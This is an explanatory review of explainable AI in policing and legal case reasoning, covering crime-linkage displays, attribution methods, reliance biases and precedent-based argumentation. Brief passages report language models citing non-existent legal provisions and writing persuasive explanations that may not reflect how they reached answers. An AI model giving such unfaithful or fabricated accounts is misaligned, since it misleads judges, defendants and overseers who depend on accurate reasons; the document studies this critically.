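# Explanations from AI tools in criminal investigation and legal case reasoning: whom they serve and whether they improve judgement

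## What the tools do, who receives the explanations, and what an explanation can be

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools for criminal investigation and legal work take in police records, crime reports or case files and return advice, such as a list of offences that one person may have committed, a district to patrol or the likely outcome of a case. Many attach an explanation, meaning information about why the system produced that output. The field that builds such explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that most XAI methods serve engineers who want to find faults in a model. Police officers and courts want other things from these methods.

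Analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency have tried out an AI tool for crime linkage, the task of finding crimes that the same person may have committed. Their unit searches a database of around 37,000 sexual offences by strangers. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool's screen. The analyst picks one offence, and the tool ranks others by the estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the same offender committed both. Five coloured cells beside each probability represent similarity of behaviour, distance between the places, time between the offences, difference in time of day and difference in the victims' ages. A deeper colour means that the feature contributed more to the score. A separate window, the behavioural matrix, lists the recorded behaviours that the crimes share, without using the AI.

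If one crime ranks near the top with a dark cell for distance and a pale one for behaviour, the analyst has to decide whether the file is worth an afternoon's work. The colours help her because she may know that many unrelated offences happen around that railway station. If the link reached a courtroom, a defence lawyer would want to know whether someone had entered the place and date correctly, whether an equally accurate model would have ranked the pair lower, and whether evidence that the model never received points to someone else. To treat the two offences as one person's work, the judge would need reasons that the law of evidence accepts and that the judge could write down, and a dark blue cell does not provide them.

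### The tools and the people who receive their advice

Area-prediction tools, such as the Dutch Crime Anticipation System, mark places where crime seems likely so that commanders can send patrols there. Intake systems question a person who wants to report a crime and advise whether the facts look like an offence. National Police Lab AI (2023), a research lab of Dutch universities and the Netherlands Police, lists contact with citizens, handling routine cases and searching digital evidence among the police uses of AI. Text classifiers sort reports and messages by content, and Utrecht University's *Responsible and transparent AI* describes explanations that highlight the words or sentences that led to a label. Risk scores estimate how likely a person is to offend again. The best-known is COMPAS, a US product whose maker keeps the formula secret.

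Two other kinds of tool work on legal cases. Outcome predictors estimate how a court will rule, for instance whether the European Court of Human Rights will find a violation. Language models draft legal arguments and even whole decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on drafting rulings in the style of the Polish board that hears procurement appeals, and identified a tendency to cite irrelevant or non-existent provisions as a key weakness.

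The people at the receiving end face quite different decisions.

| Recipient | Decision | What an explanation would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Crime analyst | Whether to pursue a possible link | The facts that raised the score, and a way to check them |
| Patrol officer | Whether to go where the tool points | Something to weigh against local knowledge |
| Person reporting a crime | Whether to file, add facts or drop the report | The fact that made the difference, in plain words |
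| Prosecutor | Whether the evidence supports a charge | A clear line between evidence and prediction |
| Defence lawyer | Whether and how to contest the advice | The inputs, their errors, and what the model left out |
| Judge | Whether to accept a conclusion, and on what stated grounds | Reasons that the law recognises |
| Oversight body | Whether the tool should be in use at all | Behaviour and errors over many cases |

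Most of these people need a local explanation, which concerns one case, but the oversight body needs a global one, which concerns how the model works overall. The two can differ, as Górski notes of credit scoring, where income may carry half the weight across all applicants while credit history determines the outcome of a particular application.

The value of an explanation also depends on whether the advice was right. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025), from Europol's Innovation Lab, describes a hypothetical camera system that picks out a passer-by for an identity check. A correctly identified fugitive learns little from an explanation, but an innocent person mistaken for the fugitive has good reason to want one. A fugitive whom the system missed will not ask. So the demand for explanations comes mostly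 from people the system wrongly flags, rather than from its operators.

*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) found that police staff interviewed at one agency wanted more than an explanation of the model. They also wanted to review input data that an AI might misread and to validate its output.

### Kinds of explanation

Some models, which specialists call interpretable, need no separate explanation because anyone with some training can follow them from input to output. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests. Large neural networks cannot be followed this way, so developers add an explanation afterwards using a second method. Zocholl and colleagues warn that if the explanation highlights something absurd, the fault may lie in the model,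 the explanation method or both. An interpretable model avoids this difficulty and may be just as accurate on simple tasks, but it is often less accurate on images or long, messy texts.

Feature attribution, the method behind displays like the coloured cells, scores how much each input contributed to an output. LIME, a common technique, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, feeds them to the model and records how the output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original case most heavily, and reports the weights. This weighted sum is a surrogate model, which is a second, accessible model that imitates the one under study. Here it imitates the model only for cases close to the original.

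SHAP, the other common technique, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose a linkage model gives an average pair of crimes a 0.10 probability of having the same offender. Closeness in place alone raises this to 0.30, similar behaviour alone raises it to 0.20, and both together raise it to 0.60. Closeness therefore adds 0.20 if it is considered first and 0.40 if it is considered after behaviour, and SHAP assigns it the average, 0.30. Behaviour is assigned 0.20 in the same way. The two contributions add up to 0.50, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.60. They describe how the model reached its output but do not show whether closeness is good evidence of a common offender.

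Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Zocholl and colleagues applied four of them to the same image, model and output, and got four clearly different maps of which parts of the image mattered. They regard such disagreement as the major obstacle to practical use and see no theoretical solution in sight.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to be different for the output to change. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) give the example of a driver fined for running a red light, who would not have been fined if they had stopped. They distinguish this from a semi-factual explanation, which names a fact that made no difference, such as the colour of the car, since the driver would have been fined whatever its colour. Both suit the way people usually ask why something happened, with an expected alternative in mind.

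Explanations can also take forms that lawyers already use. A system may show similar past cases with the same outcome, on the principle that like cases should be treated alike, or a similar case with the opposite outcome. It may give a rule of the form "if these facts hold, then this outcome". One technique, LORE, extracts such a rule for a single decision from the model's behaviour, along with rules showing which changes would reverse the decision. The system may also set out arguments for and against a conclusion. For example, a shared and unusual behaviour supports a link between two crimes, the suspect's stay abroad on one of the dates attacks that conclusion, and a doubtful passport stamp attacks the alibi. An argumentation framework records which arguments attack which, and a procedure determines which ones a reader can accept. Prajescu and Confalonieri think this form suits law best,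 because legal rules have exceptions and the parties dispute them. Their argument is conceptual, and they list testing in real judicial settings among the open problems.

Free text from a language model is the newest kind of explanation and the easiest to read. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at the Dutch police lab, calls such text highly plausible but questionably faithful, meaning that it sounds convincing but may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model writes its explanation by the same process that produces its answers, with no access to a record of how it reached them. People often find the text persuasive even when the answer is wrong. The paper therefore recommends treating the text as an argument for a person to check, and limiting the model to offering arguments, not final decisions.

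### Fidelity, and why a faithful explanation may still not be a good reason

The doubt about free-text explanations concerns their fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the system actually computed. Nobody can read a large network's true reason directly, so researchers test fidelity indirectly. They may keep only the words an explanation highlights and check whether the prediction stays the same, or delete those words and check whether it changes. The results vary with both the model and the method. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models edit a text so that their own prediction would change, then checked whether it did. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. Low fidelity is therefore not a permanent feature of language models' self-explanations, although an edit that changes a prediction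 is easier to check than a paragraph of reasons.

High fidelity alone is not enough for a lawyer, though. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict human-rights violations and extracted the passages on which its predictions rested. The passages scored well on fidelity but differed substantially from the reasons that legal experts found in the same cases. If the extraction was accurate, the model based its predictions on something other than legal reasons.

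Those experts were looking for a justification, meaning reasons that would support an output under the law or the evidence, whether or not the system used them. Legal theory has long made a similar distinction for human judges. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, separate the process of discovery, in which a judge reaches a conclusion with the help of intuition and tacit knowledge, from the later work of building an account that the parties and the public can examine. Górski adds that nobody asks for the pattern of firing neurons in the judge's head, and that much of XAI offers the machine equivalent.

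The law requires decisions to be justified because they are binding and people must be able to challenge them. Under the Brazilian constitution, a judicial decision without reasons is void, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) notes, and virtually every country under the rule of law imposes a comparable duty. In US administrative law, the legality of a decision depends on the reasons the agency gave for it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that stated reasons also partly make up for the public's limited ability to watch officials at work.

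Whether a legal argument from an AI system must reflect how the system reached its result depends on how the reader uses the output. If a judge accepts a conclusion purely on the strength of the argument, the system's process does not matter, but its score should then carry no weight of its own. If the judge also relies on the score (0.8, for example), the true basis of that score matters a great deal. The problem hardly arises with a system that reasons from explicit rules, since the argument can follow the steps that led to the result. Rotolo and Sartor observe that with an opaque model, the legal argument has to be a parallel exercise that mimics the model's inference. A reader who thinks such an argument shows how the model produced the score will trust the score for the wrong reason.

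*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) raises a further problem for the defence lawyer, which is how little a person may be able to prove with the usual explanations. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval. That looks wrong, and it may well show that the model errs for some applicants with similar data, but it does not show that the model erred about this applicant. The paper names three kinds of evidence that do bear on the decision at hand: incorrect data about the person, conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models, and overlooked facts that would overturn the result. These match the defence lawyer's three questions about the linkage screen, and the coloured cells provide none of this evidence. The cells can still indicate where to look first, since an error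 in a feature that barely affected the score is unlikely to change the ranking. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) makes a complete record of rule, input and authority a precondition for any challenge, since people cannot contest what was never recorded.

### Trust, reliance and two biases

An explanation may be faithful and legally sound without helping the person who reads it. The usual measure of this help is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish this from trust, which is an attitude, and from reliance, which is following advice whether it is right or wrong. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

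An invented example shows how much these can differ. A tool labels each of 100 pairs of crimes as linked, and 70 of the labels are correct. An analyst reviews these pairs without explanations and a comparable set with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Her trust, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Right advice that she follows (of 70) | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong advice that she follows (of 30) | 12 | 19 |
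| All advice that she follows | 68 | 82 |
| Correct decisions | 56 + 18 = 74 | 63 + 11 = 74 |

She now follows the tool more often and trusts it more, which a survey of her trust would have counted as a success, but she is right exactly as often as before. She misses seven fewer true links and accepts seven more false ones. These errors are hardly equivalent in a criminal investigation, because a false link can lead detectives to an innocent person.

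*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result without using invented tables. In the study, retired Dutch police officers received area predictions with different explanations. Officers who saw text and pictures together reported more trust, about 61 against 41 for the other groups on a scale from −100 to 100, but did not make better choices. These figures are only suggestive because the study had just twelve officers spread over four groups. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who reported more trust in a system followed its advice more often. But trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation, and people who follow advice more often are not necessarily better at judging when to follow it.

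Final decisions also have a weakness as a measure, because an analyst who agrees with the tool may have weighed its advice or may have thought the same all along. Most recent experiments therefore ask for a judgement before and after the advice appears. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to follow correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. Police officers can also cross-check a recommendation, an option that many experiments leave out. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025) argues that a good explanation gives an officer grounds to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation.

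Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice without checking it enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people both to act on incorrect advice and to overlook problems that a system failed to flag. In linkage screening, the second error would be to miss a true link that the tool left off its list. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the bias also matters legally, because rules may presuppose a human decision when a machine in fact steered it.

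It is unclear how strong automation bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The three studies that found the bias among experts doing realistic tasks found much less of it. Results from online workers are probably a poor guide to how readily a trained analyst will defer to a tool.

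Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept advice because it agrees with what one already thinks. *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023), from the Dutch research project ALGOPOL, summarises an experiment in which officers trusted a predictive system only when it confirmed their prior judgement, and an explanation did not change that. An officer with this bias will reject correct advice that contradicts a hunch and accept wrong advice that supports it. A more persuasive explanation might lead an officer to abandon a mistaken hunch, but it would also make wrong advice harder to resist.

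### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal theory can prove that a conclusion follows from a given set of cases or rules, but it cannot prove that real disputes fit the model or that anyone understands the proof. Interviews and surveys record what people want and believe but are a weak guide to what they do, so Woodhams and colleagues also watched analysts at work. Computer tests measure fidelity and agreement with legal sources on thousands of cases, but involve no readers. Only controlled experiments can show that an explanation caused better or worse decisions, but their tasks are simplified and their participants are mostly lay people, as in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Field researchers observe real work, usually without a comparison group and often without knowing whether the advice was right. Statutes, judgments and audits show what affected people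 may demand and what some obtained, but they reveal very little about people who never learned that a tool had played a part.

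## Formal theory: explaining a decision by arguing from past cases

A lawyer who argues from precedent looks for an earlier case that her side won and argues that the new case is like it, while her opponent looks for differences. Researchers began to program this exchange in the 1980s, and others later turned it into a mathematical theory of when past decisions settle a new case. Some of them now use the theory to explain each new output of a machine-learning system, by treating the system's training examples as decided cases and arguing from them.

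### From HYPO to CATO

Rissland and Ashley built the program HYPO for US trade-secrets law. In a typical dispute, one company (the plaintiff) claims that another (the defendant) obtained and used its confidential information. HYPO could cite a precedent for either side. It could also distinguish a precedent, by pointing to a difference that weakens the comparison, or answer it with a counterexample, a similar case with the opposite outcome.

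CATO, which Aleven developed in the 1990s to teach this style of argument, added ways to argue about how much a difference between cases matters. It describes each case by its factors, which are legally relevant fact patterns that favour one side without settling the case. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) lists 26, thirteen for each side. CATO arranges the factors in a hierarchy under more abstract concerns. For example, bribing the plaintiff's employee and deceiving the plaintiff are both improper means of getting information. A lawyer can therefore play down the difference between a precedent involving deception and a new case involving bribery, while her opponent can emphasise it. One factor can stand in for another only if the two share an ancestor in the hierarchy, and the closer the ancestor, the more persuasive the argument. Researchers still use CATO's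 list, most recently in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), which looks for signals of these factors inside language models.

### When a precedent binds

HYPO and CATO produce arguments for both sides but have no test for when precedent dictates a court's decision. Horty's theory of precedential constraint provides one. Its simpler version, the result model, uses a fortiori reasoning, under which a plaintiff must win if an earlier plaintiff won with a weaker case.

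Take a precedent *c* and a new case *f*. Let pro(*c*) be the factors in the precedent that favour the side that won it, and con(*c*) the factors that favour the side that lost. Let pro(*f*) and con(*f*) be the factors in the new case that favour those same two sides. The precedent forces the same outcome in the new case exactly when

pro(*c*) ⊆ pro(*f*) and con(*f*) ⊆ con(*c*).

The new case must contain every factor that helped the winning side in the precedent. Any factors against that side must also have been present in the precedent, where the court found them too weak to change the result.

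Horty's other version, the reason model, also takes account of the reason the judge gave. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sets out both models. Suppose a plaintiff won a case in which the defendant had deceived her and she had taken security measures, and the judge named the deception alone as sufficient reason. Under the reason model, a later plaintiff who had been deceived would win even if she had taken no security measures, provided that the defendant had no new factors in his favour. The result model leaves the later case open because it lacks one of the factors that favoured the first plaintiff. Training data record outcomes without reasons, so the work on machine learning uses the result model.

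Precedents can also contradict each other. In an example from *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), a plaintiff wins one case and a second plaintiff, with a stronger case, loses. A third case can then resemble both so closely that one precedent requires a win and the other a loss, and the facts alone cannot settle which to follow. A real court would ask which precedent is more recent and which court decided it. A collection of cases that contains such a conflict is called inconsistent. Liu and colleagues proved that a collection is consistent exactly when some classifier could reproduce all its decisions without ever changing a side's win to a loss because that side's case got stronger. Ordinary datasets are often inconsistent.

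### The trade-secrets example

*A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) illustrates its method with six factors, two precedents and a new case.

| Factor | Favours | Precedent c1 (plaintiff won) | Precedent c2 (defendant won) | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant deceived the plaintiff | Plaintiff | Yes | | |
| Defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee | Plaintiff | | Yes | Yes |
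| Plaintiff took security measures | Plaintiff | Yes | | Yes |
| Information is obtainable elsewhere | Defendant | Yes | Yes | |
| Product is reverse-engineerable | Defendant | | | Yes |
| Plaintiff disclosed the secret to outsiders | Defendant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

c1 does not force a win for the new plaintiff. It would do so only if the new case had both deception and security measures, and no factor for the defendant beyond the two in c1. The new case has security measures but no deception, and its product is reverse-engineerable, which is a factor for the defendant that c1 lacks.

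The plaintiff lost c2, so the roles are reversed. c2 would force a win for the defendant only if the new case had both of the defendant's factors from c2 and no factor for the plaintiff except the bribe. Both conditions fail again, because the information is not obtainable elsewhere and this plaintiff also took security measures.

The failures of each precedent form its set of relevant differences from the new case:

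D(*c*, *f*) = (pro(*c*) ∖ pro(*f*)) ∪ (con(*f*) ∖ con(*c*))

D(c1, *f*) = {deceived, reverse-engineerable}

D(c2, *f*) = {obtainable elsewhere, security measures}

The sign ∖ means "without", so the first bracket contains the factors for the earlier winner that the new case lacks, and the second contains the factors against that side that are only in the new case. A court must follow a precedent's outcome exactly when the precedent's set of differences is empty. Neither precedent's set is empty here, so a court could decide for either company without contradicting either precedent.

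Prakken and Ratsma judge which of two precedents is closer to a new case by whether one precedent's set of differences from that case contains the other's. They prove that this method can never rank one precedent as closer if the two had opposite outcomes and both differ from the new case. The differences from a precedent that the plaintiff won are strengths that the new plaintiff lacks or weaknesses that she has, while the differences from one that the plaintiff lost are strengths that she has or weaknesses that she lacks. No factor can be in both sets, so neither set can contain the other.

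### The explanation game

Suppose a machine-learning system has predicted a win for the plaintiff, and someone wants to know why. Prakken and Ratsma's method explains the prediction through a game in which the computer plays both a proponent, who defends the prediction, and an opponent, who attacks it.

The proponent opens by citing a best precedent, here c1. A precedent is best if it has the predicted outcome and no other case with that outcome has only some of the same differences from the new case. The opponent has three attacks, and the proponent can answer each of them.

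| Opponent's attack | Proponent's possible answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody deceived the new plaintiff | The bribe takes the place of the deception, or the fact that the information is no longer obtainable elsewhere makes up for it |
| The product is reverse-engineerable | This takes the place of "obtainable elsewhere" in c1, or the bribe outweighs it |
| The defendant won c2 | With the two answers above, c1 has no relevant differences from the new case |

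The last answer changes the facts of the precedent c1. It replaces deception with bribery, then "obtainable elsewhere" with "reverse-engineerable". This gives a case with a bribe, security measures, a reverse-engineerable product and disclosure to outsiders, which are exactly the facts of the new case. If a court had decided such a case for the plaintiff, she would have to win the new case too, and c2 would no longer count as a better guide.

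A player with no move left loses. The explanation is a winning strategy for the proponent, drawn as a tree with an answer to every attack the opponent could make. In the theory of argumentation frameworks, such a strategy proves that the cited precedent belongs to the grounded extension. This is the smallest set of arguments that contains every argument it can defend against attack and whose members do not attack each other.

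A reader who wants to contest the prediction can use the tree to find the weak points. To accept the prediction on these grounds, she has to accept that a bribe is as bad as a lie, and that a product competitors can take apart helps the defendant no more than information they can find elsewhere. She may well reject the second assumption, since taking a product apart can be slow and expensive.

The game can also be used to defend the opposite prediction, a win for the defendant. The proponent would cite c2, and the opponent would object that in the new case the information is not obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff took security measures. The proponent could answer that a reverse-engineerable product helps the defendant as much as information obtainable elsewhere, and that it also outweighs the security measures. If the opponent then cited c1, the proponent would defeat it with the rewritten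 c2 and win again.

Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win if at least one precedent with the predicted outcome shares a factor in favour of that outcome with the new case. This is because the rules allow an empty answer, which amounts to asserting that a difference does not matter. They concede that this is a weak justification when the precedents force the opposite outcome, though the reader at least learns that the prediction contradicts the precedents. The existence of an explanation is therefore no evidence that the prediction is right, and any evidence must come from how much the reader has to assume.

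Bench-Capon criticises the same example on different grounds. The tree gives two answers to each distinction but does not show which succeeds. Replacing deception with a bribe makes sense because both are improper means. Setting the absence of deception against the availability of the information makes much less sense, because availability concerns whether there was a secret at all. A trade-secrets lawyer will see this at once, but other readers may not.

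His remedy is to organise the argument by legal issues. CATO's two main issues are whether the information was a trade secret, where the defendant bears the burden of proof, and whether the defendant misappropriated it, where the plaintiff does. Since nobody disputes that the defendant used improper means, the difference between a lie and a bribe no longer matters. Bench-Capon cites a real precedent on the effect of reverse engineering, *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, which concerned the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. The defendants argued that others could easily duplicate the recipe, and the court held that this alone did not prevent it from being a trade secret. The precedent c2 is not a counterexample on secrecy either, because the plaintiff in that case took no security measures.

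Splitting cases by issue also reduces the number of precedents needed. With 26 factors there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible combinations, so a lawyer can nearly always find some difference between a precedent and a new case. In Bench-Capon's scheme no issue depends on more than five factors or sub-issues, so even the largest has only 32 combinations, and he estimates that fewer than 150 precedents would settle all the issues. However, somebody must first write down the structure of the law, much as the builders of rule-based systems do, because the training data does not contain it.

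### Factors with degrees

Many legally relevant facts are matters of degree. A dimension is a factor with a range of values, ordered by how strongly each value favours a side. HYPO's scale for security measures runs from minimal measures, through controlled access to the premises and restrictions on visitors, to restrictions on the company's own employees. Another dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the plaintiff disclosed the secret, and a higher number favours the defendant.

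With dimensions, a precedent forces its outcome if the new case is at least as good for the earlier winner on every one of them. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, write this as

*G* ⪯ₛ *F* if and only if *G*(*d*) ⪯ₛ *F*(*d*) for every dimension *d*,

where *G* holds the facts of a precedent that side *s* won, *F* holds the new facts, and ⪯ₛ means "is no better for *s* than". They illustrate it with the risk of reoffending, on the assumption that youth and prior offences both raise the risk. If an earlier decision put a 30-year-old with five prior offences at high risk, a 24-year-old with ten must be at high risk as well. A 40-year-old with ten is stronger on one dimension and weaker on the other, so this precedent leaves the case open.

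Finer descriptions make it harder for precedents to bind. In the version of the trade-secrets example with degrees, the plaintiff in c1 restricted visitors, whereas the new plaintiff only controlled access to the premises. Without degrees, the factor "security measures" was present in both cases and made no difference, but now the opponent can cite it as a further difference. The game becomes simpler. The opponent lists everything on which the new case is worse than the precedent, and the proponent replies that the points on which it is better compensate, such as the bribe and the disclosure to 10 outsiders instead of 20.

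All this assumes that a dimension always favours the same side, whatever the other facts are. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat a counterexample from Prakken and Sartor, in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging but together are a reason to go. The theory still works if a fact counts for more in some cases than in others, as closeness in place might in crime linkage. But if the fact favours one side in some cases and the other side in others, the theory may treat a precedent as binding when it is not.

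### Justifying an output without seeing the model

The method uses the training data, the system's output and information about which outcome each feature favours. It doesn't use the system's inner workings. Prakken and Ratsma acknowledge that the explanation therefore shows how a different, more accessible model could justify the prediction, and that it may have nothing in common with how the system reached it. For example, a classifier might have predicted a win for the plaintiff because of a quirk in the data about disclosure, and the game would still produce its argument about bribes and lies.

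They defend the method by arguing that a justification gives the reader something to criticise. When the precedents do not force the predicted outcome, either the classifier or the theory may be wrong, and the game lists what a person would have to accept for the prediction to stand. This is more useful than a list of feature scores because the game ties the bribe to a specific past decision and a specific claim about similarity, which a lawyer can dispute.

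Rudin objects to using a second model to explain a classifier's predictions after the fact. If the second model is as good as the classifier, the classifier is redundant, and if it is worse, it may lead people to reject correct predictions. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can understand directly when the stakes are high. Prakken and Ratsma reply that their method only argues for the prediction it receives and makes none of its own. That answers the objection about redundancy, but it also means that the method provides no independent prediction that could expose the classifier's errors. On Rudin's recommendation, they say only that researchers should develop and test both approaches.

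As with any parallel argument, the defence is weaker for a reader who relies on the system's score as well. It also assumes that weak predictions come with visibly weak justifications, which a computer can test.

### Tests on three datasets

Prakken and Ratsma ran their method on three public, non-legal datasets, which describe mushrooms, customers of a telephone company and applicants to a master's programme. They used each feature's correlation with the outcome to set its direction. They then treated each case in turn as the new case, with its recorded outcome as the output to explain, and all the others as possible precedents.

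| | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Poisonous or edible | Customer leaves or stays | Applicant admitted or refused |
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| Cases with a trivial explanation | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |
| Cases consistent with the rest | 98.8% | 48.4% | 79.8% |

When around 80 or 100 precedents are equally good, which one the reader sees is more or less arbitrary, and a different one could lead to a different argument.

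An explanation is trivial when the cited precedent has no relevant differences from the new case, so the opponent has nothing to distinguish. This can be a good result, because a past decision then forces the outcome. But it also means that distinguishing and downplaying were not used in over 90% of cases. Such precedents are easier to find in larger datasets. For a random 500 of the telephone customers, only 62% of explanations were trivial.

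A large dataset also makes it easier to find precedents for the wrong answer. Only 48% of the telephone customers were consistent with the rest. For the other 52%, the data contained a customer with the opposite outcome and no relevant differences, so the method could have explained the wrong prediction as trivially as the right one. In one example from the admissions data, the explanation has to include both a weaker applicant who got in and a stronger one who did not.

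The most informative test used the predictions of real classifiers. For admissions, 95% of correct predictions had a trivial explanation, against 69% of incorrect ones, so a reader could have treated the lack of one as a sign that the prediction might be wrong. For the full set of telephone customers, the figures were 97% and 94%. If a classifier is right about 80 customers in 100, these rates mean that about 78 correct and 19 incorrect predictions get a trivial explanation. A reader who sees one should therefore raise her confidence in the prediction from 80% to only about 80.5%.

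The errors are hard to spot because a classifier tends to go wrong on customers who looked just like loyal ones but left anyway, and the data contain many precedents for such customers staying. The best classifier for the customer data scored 0.89 on consistent cases and 0.72 on inconsistent ones, on a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Prakken and Ratsma therefore suggest telling the reader when the precedents conflict, which seems more useful than citing any single precedent.

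Non-trivial explanations also had problems. One compares a customer whom the system expects to stay with a precedent who did stay. The new customer had been with the company for three months less and had spent $21 less in total. To accept the prediction, the reader has to accept that other differences make up for this, such as the customer being a man and paying by automatic bank transfer. The reader can see this assumption, but it is a set of correlations, and nobody could say by what principle a bank transfer outweighs three months of membership. The comparison with legal argument fails here because CATO used a hierarchy of legal concerns.

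No users took part in these tests, which measure how often the method can produce an argument and how strained that argument is. They don't measure whether people understand the argument or make better decisions with it.

### Better precedents, and precedents without labels

Later work has dealt with several of these faults, of which the surplus of best precedents was the easiest to reduce. Under the original definition, a precedent with one difference from the new case does not rule out another with twenty, unless that one difference is among the twenty. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *Justification in Case-Based Reasoning*, instead define the best precedent as the one that the new case is worse than on the fewest dimensions, and use the number of identical values to break ties. On the same three datasets, this cut the average number of best precedents from 82, 77 and 106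 to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. They call the new definition somewhat ad hoc, and it treats every dimension as equally important, which a lawyer would not.

The method, now called a fortiori case-based argumentation, has also attracted interest from the police. Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation*, tackle the conflicts between precedents. Peters works at the Netherlands Police as well as Utrecht University. Earlier tests had made the data consistent by deleting cases, more than 11% of them for the telephone customers. The new version keeps them all and gives each precedent a score for authoritativeness. One way to calculate it is

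α(*c*) = *n*ₐ / (*n*ₐ + *n*_d),

where *n*ₐ is the number of cases at least as strong as *c* that had the same outcome, including *c* itself, and *n*_d is the number of equally strong or stronger cases that went the other way. A precedent with three cases on its side and one against it scores 0.75. Since a precedent with no company at all would score a perfect 1, the version that worked best also considers how large a share of the whole collection supports the precedent.

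Precedents with high scores then take priority. In a sample of 6,000 people from the COMPAS data on reoffending, the original rules produced 492,176 instances in which a precedent forced an outcome that another precedent contradicted, and using the scores reduced that number to zero. The conflicting cases are still in the data, though, and a reader who sees only the well-supported precedent will not learn of them unless the display shows them separately.

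Peters and colleagues also wanted a version that works without the labelled training data. They report that at the Dutch police, privacy rules sometimes keep the labels from staff who are allowed to use the classifier, and that commercial suppliers often withhold them too. They therefore build the collection of precedents from the classifier's own earlier outputs. In the telephone customer data, this produced about as many precedents and trivial explanations as the true labels did, and fewer conflicts.

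Conflicts become fewer partly because the classifier gets the exceptional cases wrong and its errors then enter the record as precedents, so the drop is not necessarily a good sign. If a linkage tool wrongly connected offences around one railway station, its past outputs would provide ample support for the next wrong connection. Peters and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the justification comes closer to what the classifier has learnt, and they insist that users must know which version they have. The advantage is doubtful for a defence lawyer, who would be told that similar cases had the same outcome when those outcomes were only the same system's earlier outputs.

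### Real data and the latest versions

Van Woerkom and colleagues turned the theory into software that uses automated logic to check whether a set of cases forces an outcome, and applied it to the COMPAS data. They searched for landmark cases, whose outcomes no other case forces, and found that a fairly small number of them forced the outcomes of almost all the other cases. This could help an oversight body, which could more realistically read a short list of landmarks than thousands of files. Van Woerkom's doctoral thesis, *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (2025), extends the theory and uses COMPAS again as a case study in transparency.

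The 2024 paper also proves that no finite set of precedents can settle every case, even with only two dimensions, so a police force cannot cover everyone by collecting more data. For example, a person may be older than everyone whom past decisions put at high risk, and have more prior offences than everyone whom they put at low risk. The high-risk precedents don't apply because this person is older, and the low-risk precedents don't apply because this person has more prior offences.

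The original method left the compensating reply undefined. *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) defines it using preferences between sets of dimensions, which experts can supply or a program can derive from the classifier's SHAP scores. With derived preferences, one set of dimensions can make up for another only if the classifier gives it far more weight. This brings some information about the classifier back into the explanation and so should improve its fidelity, but it also makes the explanation less independent of the classifier. If a recidivism model gives too much weight to age, the derived preferences will let age outweigh everything else, and the argument will present the model's mistake as a legal reason. Preferences from experts avoid that problem, but then the argument again reflects the experts' view of the domain rather than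 how the classifier weighs the dimensions.

The newest work, *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2026), uses the game itself to predict the outcome instead of a separate classifier. The program tries to justify each of the two outcomes, and empty answers are no longer allowed. If it can justify only one, it predicts that one. If it can justify both or neither, it falls back on the more common outcome. Whenever the fallback is not needed, the argument is the actual basis of the prediction, which removes the central limit of the original method.

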